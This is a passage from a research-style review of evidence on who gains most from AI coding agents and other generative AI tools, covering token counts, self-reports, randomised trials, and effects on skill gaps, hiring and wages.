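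Some token use isn't tied to the week's commits. Weeks without a commit accounted for only 4% of all tokens, but by the researchers' best estimates, up to about two fifths of tokens did not vary with the number of commits. That is an upper limit, because it includes the fixed number of tokens needed to use an agent and the tokens behind code that people wrote by hand. Work other than coding helps to explain the rest. In a company survey, 89% of technical employees' evaluations of the coding agents came from employees who had used the agent that week for something else, such as analysing data, research or planning. Some of that work is valuable and some is waste, and token counts can't be used to separate the two.

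Commits are a rough measure of work, which might explain part of the weak relationship. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this using lines changed, a 1% rise in commits went with a 0.48% rise in tokens instead of 0.26%. If tokens rose in proportion to work, the figure would be near 1%. JetBrains also builds AI coding tools, and some of its engineers may have been testing them, which would add tokens without adding commits.

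Token use also varies for reasons unrelated to the engineer. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), agents solving the same problems in several languages produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python, depending on the model. An engineer assigned to an OCaml project would therefore look like a heavier user than one doing the same work in Python. Engineers also have a reason to run up their token counts once managers reward token use.

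### People misjudge their own speed

Asking engineers how much AI helps them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet afterwards believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

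Self-reports are an unreliable way to compare engineers' gains because people don't all overestimate by the same amount. In an earlier trial of Copilot that Lobentanzer also reviews, freelance developers estimated their gain at about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Two engineers may therefore report different gains because of what they have read.

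The wording of the question also matters, because employers will get a higher number if they ask about speed than if they ask about value. Respondents to that survey said AI made them three times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both can be true if people use AI to quickly do low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Self-reports also miss the extra work that AI use creates for other people. In the JetBrains survey, technical users of the coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week. But 55% of the 299 people who answered a separate question had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have dealt with it than other staff (73% against 50%).

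Timing engineers used to avoid most of these problems, but agents have made timing harder too. In February 2026, METR announced changes to its experiments and said it considered its timings unreliable for developers who run several agents at once (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reproduced by Conffab). If an engineer starts three agents at nine o'clock and merges all three results at ten, each task could be counted as taking an hour or twenty minutes.

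To find out whether its gap is growing, a team would do better to compare each engineer's merged changes with that engineer's earlier record, and to count reviewing and rework as well. It would still need several months of data, because weekly output varies so much. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly commits were typically half or double that person's average, a swing as large as the effect Demirer and colleagues found for synchronous agents.

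## Which software engineers gain most

The same average gain from an AI tool can narrow or widen the gap between colleagues. The tool has a levelling effect if it raises the output of weaker or less experienced engineers by a larger percentage, and an amplifying effect if stronger or more experienced engineers gain the larger percentage. Studies of software engineers have found both effects. A strong enough levelling effect would refute the third premise of the argument about split teams, provided the weaker engineers use the tools.

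### Knowledge that novices lack, judgement that experts have

AI coding tools may narrow the gap between novices and experts because programmers spend much of their time finding out things like which function to call or what an error message means. Experienced engineers already know many of these answers, so a model trained on huge amounts of public code, which can supply them in seconds, saves novices more time.

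AI coding tools may amplify differences in skill because the engineer still has to decide what to build, describe it precisely and notice when the result is wrong. According to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems. An engineer who can't tell which changes are good will either merge faulty code or lose hours tracing the faults.

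Both mechanisms can affect the same two people. Suppose a novice needs ten hours for a task and spends seven of them looking things up and typing, while an expert needs four hours and spends two of them on the same things. Autocomplete that halves this part of the work brings the novice down to 6.5 hours (35% less) and the expert to three (25% less), which narrows the gap between them. Now suppose an agent writes all the code but leaves a subtle error in it. The expert describes the job, spots the error and gets it fixed in one hour, a saving of 75%. The novice describes the job in an hour and spends seven more finding the error, a saving of 20%. With the agent, the novice takes eight times as long as the expert, up from 2.5 times with no tool.

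These numbers are invented, but they show why a result about autocomplete may not apply to agents. Which engineers gain most depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and how hard those mistakes are to see. If agents rarely made errors that a novice couldn't find, the expert's advantage in the second case would mostly disappear.

### Three company trials of autocomplete

The best-known evidence that AI coding tools narrow the gap between engineers comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). It analysed three trials in which companies gave GitHub Copilot, then still an autocomplete tool, to randomly selected developers.

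Microsoft ran the first trial from September 2022 to April 2023 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, and offered Copilot to half of them. Accenture's trial covered 320 developers in Southeast Asia in the second half of 2023, and the company also provided training and asked managers to encourage use. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers to use Copilot in autumn 2023, but in random order, so some teams got it up to six weeks before others.

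Many of the developers who received the offer ignored it. Only 8.5% of the chosen group at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminder emails the following February to lift that to 42.5%. The researchers therefore compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference:

effect on users = (difference in output between the two groups) ÷ (difference in the share using Copilot)

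Across the three companies, Copilot raised the number of pull requests its users completed each week by 26%. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Microsoft was the only company to share data on seniority. Cui and colleagues divided its developers in three ways: by time at the company (the median was between two and four years), by grade, and by how many pull requests they had completed before the trial. In the last column, a build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program.

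| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer to the company | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer at the company | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior grades | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior grades | +7% | +16% | +13% |
| Less productive before | +33% | +28% | +30% |
| More productive before | +24% | +14% | +18% |

Newer, junior and less productive developers gained more in every comparison, but none of the nine differences is statistically significant. Even the largest gap, between junior and senior developers in pull requests, would turn up about 13% of the time if Copilot helped both groups equally. The nine comparisons also overlap heavily because they divide the same people and measure the same work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's abstract mentions "greater productivity gains" for less experienced developers without qualification,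 which is a stronger claim than this table supports.

Cui and colleagues do report significant differences when they compare employees who were offered Copilot with those who were not, regardless of who used it. Among newer employees, those offered it completed 15% more pull requests, while among longer-serving employees, those offered it completed 5% fewer. This is not strong evidence for levelling, because the paper's figures for Microsoft imply that the offer raised the share using Copilot by only about 18 percentage points, averaged over those months. For so few users to produce the whole effect, Copilot would have had to raise a newer employee's output by some 85% and cut a longer-serving employee's by 28%, both of which are unlikely for an autocomplete tool.

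New employees tend to speed up anyway as they settle in, which probably contributed too. If the analysis compared newer employees who were offered Copilot with a control group that included longer-serving employees, some of that improvement would look like a gain from Copilot. Senior developers whose teammates had Copilot may also have spent more time reviewing, since Microsoft gave or withheld the tool by team for most participants.

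The results on use are firmer. By early 2024, 82% of newer employees had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving ones, and they were more likely to keep using it. The smaller gain among longer-serving developers may therefore be partly due to people who tried Copilot and gave up. Developers who had been less productive also accepted slightly more of its suggestions (25.9% against 24.2%). They could have learned more from the suggestions or checked them less carefully.

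Even if the table is exactly right, AI tools did little to narrow the gap between engineers with low and high past output. The less productive half gained 33% and the more productive half 24%. If each percentage is relative to the group's own earlier average, the absolute gap would shrink only if the more productive half had started with less than about 1.4 times the output of the other half. That is hard to believe, because the researchers formed the two groups by ranking people on output.

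### Gains only for experienced programmers on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger sample, with more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024.

GitHub doesn't record which code came from AI, so the researchers had to work it out. They started with Python functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the human-written functions from the AI-written ones. In the 2025 preprint, the classifier scored the AI-written function as more likely to come from AI in about 96% of pairs it hadn't seen before.

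Researchers followed 100,097 American developers and compared each one's output in quarters with more AI-written code and quarters with less. In late 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and the researchers estimated that this level of use raised commits by 3.6%. Experienced developers accounted for all of that gain, and they also began using more libraries that were new to them. Early-career developers showed no significant benefit, although they used AI more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts AI's share of the code at 37% for less experienced programmers and 27% for experienced ones.

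Heavier use of AI does not necessarily mean greater benefit. The preprint found the same heavier use among newcomers, which would narrow the gap between junior and senior workers if other things were equal. Its separate estimates of the gains, however, indicated that AI was widening the gap.

The study covers far more people than the Microsoft trial and follows them for much longer, but those people chose when to use AI. A senior developer who starts a new project may both turn to AI and commit more often, so part of the 3.6% gain could come from the project. The lack of a significant gain among juniors also does not prove that they gained nothing, or even that they gained less than seniors. The classifier's mistakes pull the estimated gains toward zero, so if it misjudged juniors' code more often than seniors' code, it would hide more of the juniors' gain.

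An earlier natural experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), studied Copilot's effects on elite open-source developers. *Who is using AI to code?* cites its findings that commits rose 5.5% and that the developers' work shifted from managing projects to writing code. The effects were larger for the less able developers, so there was some levelling, but only among people who were already very good. Maintainers who code more and manage less also may not produce more overall. In Xu and Poonacha K.'s open-source data, by contrast, experienced core developers wrote less of their own code after Copilot arrived because they were reviewing other people's.

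### Experts who slowed down in 2025

In METR's 2025 trial, highly experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. This result fits neither the view that AI rewards judgement, under which they should have gained a lot, nor the view that it mainly supplies missing knowledge, under which they should still have gained a little.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who typically had over a decade of experience. They worked on their own projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. The tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed,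 the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, they couldn't inflate the result by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could with a count of commits. The researchers compared how long the tasks took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

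The result was a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Economists had predicted a 39% decrease, and machine-learning experts a 38% decrease.

When AI was allowed, the developers could still have worked without it at their usual speed, so the slowdown means that they often used it where it didn't help. Being good programmers evidently didn't make them good at judging when to use AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Willison quotes the paper's observation that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster. One person is weak evidence, but it suggests treating experience with the tool separately from programming experience.

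The trial included no novices, so it can't show who gains most, but it does show how little early-2025 tools could add for someone who already knew the code thoroughly. Trials with artificial tasks had found large gains. Becker and colleagues cite an internal Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, in which AI made developers 21% faster, and the early Copilot trial, which found a 56% gain. Participants in the Copilot trial wrote a very basic web server, and none had five years of experience with the code.

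### The follow-up and the developers who refused

The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for the ten returning developers and −4% for the 47 new ones. These figures are changes in the time taken, as in the formula above, so the minus signs mean that both groups were faster with AI. Taking 18% less time per task means finishing about 22% more tasks per hour. But the confidence intervals run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

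METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI for the $50 an hour on offer (the first trial had paid $150). Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

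Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 60% on five of them and by 5% on the other five, so all ten would take 27 hours instead of 40, a saving of about a third. If the developer submits only the second five to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

The same problem affected the first trial to some extent. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. So the 19% slowdown may have been too pessimistic an estimate even for early 2025.

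This kind of selection makes it especially hard to tell who gains most, because it removes the heaviest users from the data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for variation among the developers who remained. Overall, AI cut the time they spent on tasks by 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, and the developer who benefited most saved 25%. The overall saving rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant developers and tasks were missing and would have shown the highest gains. TFD chose these assumptions to favour large gains and gave no margins of error, so the 20% is more an illustration than an estimate.

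### What each study meant by experience

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "experience", which can mean years of programming, skill, knowledge of one codebase or sometimes just high output.

| Study | How it distinguished developers | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Time at Microsoft, grade, past pull requests | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Larger estimated gains for newer, junior and less productive developers, but uncertain |
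| *Who is using AI to code?* | Early-career or experienced | AI tools up to 2024 | Significant gains only for experienced developers |
| Becker and colleagues | No comparison, all were experts on their own code | Chat and early agents, 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR's follow-up | Returning or new participants | Agents, late 2025 | 18% and 4% less time, both uncertain |

Few studies allow a closer comparison. Wittig and colleagues screened about 4,700 papers for their review of coding assistants and found only 27 that explicitly examined developers' productivity. Across these and a group of related studies, they counted 187 different measures, of which a typical study used five. They also found that researchers don't systematically analyse confounders, the other factors that could explain a result. Experience is an obvious one, because a trial of mostly juniors and a trial of mostly veterans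 can show different average gains even though the tool works in the same way for everyone.

Separating years of programming from knowledge of the codebase removes some of the conflict. A programmer with twenty years' experience who joined Microsoft just before the trial counted as a newcomer there. The preprint measured experience by years on GitHub, so it could count the same person as a veteran. If Copilot helped this programmer navigate unfamiliar company code, the Microsoft trial would record a gain for a newcomer and the preprint would record one for an experienced developer. METR's first participants had both kinds of experience, so they had little to learn from the tool.

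In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation. They conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gains shrink or reverse on mature codebases. This would fit both the web-server task and METR's slowdown, though they acknowledge that no study they reviewed was designed to test it. METR's follow-up doesn't support it. The returning developers, whom METR had first recruited from large, mature projects, had a bigger estimated time saving than the new participants, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. With only ten returning developers, however, the difference could easily be due to chance.

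METR's first trial can't show whether the age of the code or the engineer's knowledge of it matters more, because the engineers in it all worked on old code they knew well. A new employee on an old system might gain a lot from an agent that can explain the code, or very little if the agent keeps breaking unwritten rules. A manager deciding who should get the larger budget would reach opposite conclusions in these two cases.

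Past output is a poor measure of both seniority and skill. Cui and colleagues note that senior people at the companies in their trials do less coding. The least active developers, who had the largest percentage gains in Demirer and colleagues' study, may therefore include principal engineers as well as beginners. In the Microsoft trial, grouping people by past output also produced a smaller difference in pull requests than grouping them by grade or time at the company.

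Skill at working with the tool may matter more than any of these. In a February note, METR (2026) analysed the records of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code. On the tasks where they used it, estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, even though they all had the same employer and the same agent. Running several agents at once may explain some of the difference. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gains, because people use Claude Code for the jobs it does well and might never have done some of those jobs by hand.

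Newer tools probably explain why roughly the same kind of expert went from 19% slower in METR's first trial to perhaps 18% faster in its second, in under a year. The effect of agents on juniors is much less clear, because most comparisons of juniors and seniors predate agents. In Anthropic's Claude Code sessions, people who were new to a problem succeeded less often than those who understood it. This favours the view that agents amplify existing expertise, but nobody assigned the agent or the problem at random. None of the trials above gave agents to randomly chosen juniors and seniors and compared the two groups.

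### Conflicts that remain

Cui and colleagues and *Who is using AI to code?* disagree about juniors, even though both compare developers by career stage and cover tools from the same period. Junior developers at Microsoft had an estimated 40% gain in pull requests, while early-career developers on GitHub had no detectable gain. The different settings may explain this. A company gives its juniors well-defined tasks and has seniors correct their code, so a junior who writes faster can finish more tasks. On GitHub, a beginner may be working alone on a hobby project with nobody to catch the AI's mistakes. If so, the Microsoft result is the better guide to teams, especially since Microsoft chose at random who got Copilot. But the Microsoft estimates are so imprecise that a modest amplifying effect remains possible.

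The results for experts also conflict. Experienced developers on GitHub gained from the tools available up to 2024, while METR's experts lost time with the better tools of early 2025. Part of the explanation is that the GitHub study counted commits, while METR measured time per task. A developer can make 3.6% more commits by working longer hours or splitting work up, and still take longer on each task. Knowledge of the codebase may explain the rest of the difference, since the GitHub developers were also moving into unfamiliar libraries, where experts lose some of their advantage over novices.

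In METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), every participant worked with AI. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

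This pilot used one research task, and few product engineers spend a whole day on a problem with such a clear score. But if the result holds for ordinary software work, the model an employer allows could matter more than the engineer's seniority. At Microsoft, Copilot increased pull requests by an estimated 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior developers, which implies that it raised juniors' output relative to seniors' by a factor of about 1.3 (1.40 ÷ 1.07). A factor of 1.8 between two models would outweigh that, so a company that reserved the better model for its senior engineers could widen the gap between seniors and juniors instead of narrowing it.

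## Who gains in other kinds of knowledge work

Much of the belief that generative AI narrows gaps between workers comes from research outside software. Three early studies, of business writers, customer-support staff and management consultants, found that weaker performers gained most. The models in those studies date from 2020 to 2023 and are now obsolete, but people still cite the results as evidence about AI in general.

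### Three studies that found levelling

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks each in early 2023. The tasks included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups went through a similar signup. Professionals from the same occupation graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

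ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised quality by 18%. It also narrowed the gap between people in quality, but not in speed. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades stayed where they were. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

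Most participants got these results by handing in ChatGPT's text, which is why their grades converged. A third said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. About half had edited it, mostly for no more than two minutes, and the finished pieces scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so for a while only some workers had it. The assistant, which used GPT-3, followed each customer chat and suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. An earlier version of the paper put these gains at 14% and 34%, which people still quote. The most skilled workers became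 slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* explains that the assistant had learned from successful conversations, so it passed on the best workers' habits to novices. The best workers had little to gain from suggestions based on what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these workers still followed the suggestions more and more over time. This could eventually hurt everyone, because the assistant would have fewer original answers to learn from.

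Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 on 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half were given 18 steps in developing and marketing a new shoe, a job the researchers chose because GPT-4 was good at it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 32% higher for quality than those without it.

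Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task without AI improved most with GPT-4. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, give the improvements as about 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. This probably overstates the levelling, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each consultant's score with GPT-4 to the same person's earlier score. Some people in the lower half had an off day on the first task and would have tended to do better the second time even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by also looking at how earlier and later scores were correlated in a group without ChatGPT.

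The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance, because the spreadsheet was misleading unless the reader also noticed certain details in interviews. Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand. The share was 71% among those given GPT-4 and 60% among those also given a short introduction to prompting. Graders found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

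### The same pattern with newer tools

Cruces and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, on 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after high school with people who had completed less than half or none.

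Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, this gap puts the average person in the more educated group ahead of about 71% of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, reducing the gap to 0.14.

Everyone then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But some of the gap between the two education groups came back. The people who did best on these questions had both used AI heavily and put effort into the task themselves.

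*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in customer support at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, with 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The researchers divided the workers into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings in the lowest-rated group by an estimated 0.81 points on a five-point scale, but lowered them by an estimated 0.28 points in the highest-rated group.

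Those two estimates may be too large, for the same reason as in the consulting study. In the lowest group, the average rating of workers with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a gain almost exactly equal to the estimated effect. This implies that similar workers without the assistant barely improved, though some of them had presumably just had a bad month and should have recovered. If the method counts that recovery as an effect of AI, it also exaggerates the losses at the top.

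Some separate evidence suggests that the best workers did worse. Their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. When they used the assistant, they also seemed to spend longer on other chats before coming back to a customer, so customers had to wait. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that worked well.

The weakest workers used the assistant in 39% of their chats and the strongest in 18%, but the argument about split teams holds only if the strongest workers use it more.

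### Trials in which stronger performers gained more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known contrary result, from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got a GPT-4-based business adviser. The published results show no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by more than 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well.

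The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose the AI adviser suggests ten ideas, of which three suit the business. An owner who picks those three will benefit, but one who picks three of the others may spend money on changes they would never have made without AI and end up worse off than before.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants, who stood in for people early in their careers, teach themselves a technical subject with either ordinary materials or a language model. The model helped on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. Those who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them. Those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. AI can therefore create a gap between people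 who were equally good before. Giving participants diagrams of how the ideas fit together reduced the differences, so a standard way of working may help.

Benzell and Myers (2025) list ten recent studies in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, counting seven that found levelling and three that found the opposite. The seven include studies of legal work, advertising copy and taxi driving. The three are the Kenyan experiment and two randomised trials, one in investment analysis and one in debating. Cruces and colleagues report that the more able debaters gained more from AI in the debating trial, which took place at a university competition.

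One study often cited for gains among top performers should not count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, reported that AI helped the best materials scientists most. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and had asked for its withdrawal.

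### Answers, advice and hidden errors

The two groups of studies differ most clearly in whether the tool gave people a finished answer, which makes up for missing skill, or advice, which still takes skill to use. Noy and Zhang's writers got a finished text, which a weak writer could submit as easily as a strong one. The Kenyan owners got advice and had to judge whether it suited their business.

Who chooses the task may also matter. In most of the levelling studies, the researchers or a customer had already defined the problem, so participants could often just paste the instructions into the chatbot. Noy and Zhang point out that real jobs have vaguer goals and leave people to work out what to do. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that over 70% of experiments use simple, well-defined tasks. Novices usually gain more in those experiments,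 but the results for complex tasks are mixed. But the Kenyan experiment doesn't support this explanation very well, because strong and weak owners asked similar questions.

Errors are also easier to see in some jobs. A support worker who sends a useless reply will often hear about it from the customer within minutes. In the consultants' brand case, nothing in GPT-4's answer revealed the mistake, and many highly trained people accepted it. A shop owner who follows bad advice may not see the effect for months, and by then a bad season could explain the poor sales just as well.

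These explanations are plausible but not well tested, since the studies also differ in country, model and length. The Argentine task required participants to diagnose a problem from several sources, which seems to need judgement, yet AI still narrowed the gap a lot. Better models can supply good answers for some work that used to need judgement. Coding agents are somewhere in between, because they deliver finished code that can contain hidden errors.

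A levelling effect can also reverse as a tool improves. In Benzell and Myers's model, a job consists of two tasks, and in the simplest version:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Suppose a tool can do task 1. Workers use it only if it does the task better than they do, and its capability then replaces their own skill. In the table, the stronger worker has a skill level of 4 at task 1 and 9 at task 2, and the weaker worker has levels of 1 and 4.

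| Tool's capability at task 1 | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

An early version of the tool helps only the weaker worker, so both the absolute and relative gaps shrink. Once the tool is better than both workers at task 1, all the remaining difference comes from task 2. Each improvement then adds more to the stronger worker's output than to the weaker worker's, and the absolute gap eventually exceeds its original size, while the relative gap stays at 1.5. Researchers could therefore find strong levelling with an early tool and a growing absolute gap when the same people use a better one.

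The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. If the workers with the best judgement are slow writers, a writing tool may help them first and widen the gap from the start. But the model can't explain the losses in Kenya, because it assumes people never use a tool that makes their work worse.

### Equal access in trials, unequal access at work

The levelling results compare how much weak and strong workers gain when both have the tool. Arguments about split teams are often about what happens when one worker has it and a colleague doesn't. The Argentine experiment measured each education group with and without AI, so it can be used to estimate both. The table sets the average score of less educated people without AI at zero and gives the other scores in standard deviations.

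| Who has AI | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Everyone | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Only the more educated | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Only the less educated | 1.24 | 0.55 | −0.69 |

When everyone has AI, the gap between more and less educated people shrinks by three-quarters. When only the more educated have it, the gap is two and a half times as large as without AI, and about ten times as large as when everyone has it. When only the less educated have it, they overtake the more educated.

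Unequal access can therefore be harmful even when a tool helps weaker workers most, because they also lose the most by not having it. In this experiment, less educated people scored 1.24 standard deviations lower without AI, and more educated people scored 0.83 lower. Unequal access also creates gaps between people who started out equal. If only one of two less educated people with average scores had AI, they would end up 1.24 standard deviations apart, more than twice the original gap between the education groups.

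These figures come from a single task that took about 20 minutes, so they can't show whether such gaps last. Few experiments follow workers with and without AI long enough to find out. Alibaba, for example, gave its assistant to everyone the day after the four-week trial ended, which removed the comparison group.

The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues comes closer to a two-tier team because the company introduced its assistant gradually, so some support workers had it before others. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Two people who started on the same day could therefore differ by the equivalent of four months' experience if only one had the assistant. During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still solved problems faster than they had before they got it, which suggests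 that they had learned from it.

This is good evidence that going without a tool can put a new worker behind, but not that the worker stays behind after getting it. The company also didn't choose at random who got the tool first, so the early group may have differed in other ways.

Noy and Zhang's follow-up surveys show that a brief introduction to a tool can increase its use at work for at least two months. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the people who had been offered ChatGPT during it had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. Many of the others could have signed up on their own, although about a third of non-users said their employer didn't allow ChatGPT or it was usually unavailable during the day. The surveys measured use, not output, so they can't show whether starting later hurt people's work.

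Outside experiments, unequal use is normal. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, even though people in the same occupation do very similar work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Denmark, workers who already earned more were more likely to use it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that if men and technically confident people keep adopting AI faster, existing differences in promotion could widen. Their experiment couldn't test this because almost everyone who had access to GPT-4 used it.

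### Pay and wage inequality

There is still little direct evidence on whether these gains have changed what people earn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, and most of the other trials paid participants only for taking part or for the quality of their work. A worker who solves 30% more problems an hour might get a raise. The employer might also decide it no longer needs to pay extra for experience, or needs fewer people.

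*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes two opposing effects of AI on pay. AI makes workers more productive, which tends to raise their wages. But it also reduces the expertise needed to enter an occupation, so more people compete for the same jobs, which tends to lower wages. If competition had the larger effect in well-paid occupations, wages there would fall toward those in other occupations, and inequality between occupations would shrink. If it had the larger effect in low-paid ones, inequality would grow. A trial that finds AI narrows the gap between workers can't show which of these would happen, because trials hold both the job and the workforce fixed.

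Evidence on hiring is better than evidence on wages, and so far it isn't encouraging for novices. In their September 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues called the evidence on how AI affects inequality inconclusive. They reported that American companies adopting AI had reduced hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%. On freelance websites, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20% to 50%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study in which freelancers in affected occupations lost both work and earnings. In Denmark, by contrast, any economic effects were smaller than 1%.

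Freelancers are an imperfect guide to salaried staff, because clients can stop hiring them at any time and don't have to wait for a pay review. The American hiring figures better reflect a junior engineer's situation. They also reveal a limit of the workplace trials, which included only people who already had a job. A company's novices could catch up with its experts while the company hired fewer novices, and a trial would record only that the novices had caught up.

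## When a productivity gap becomes a two-tier team

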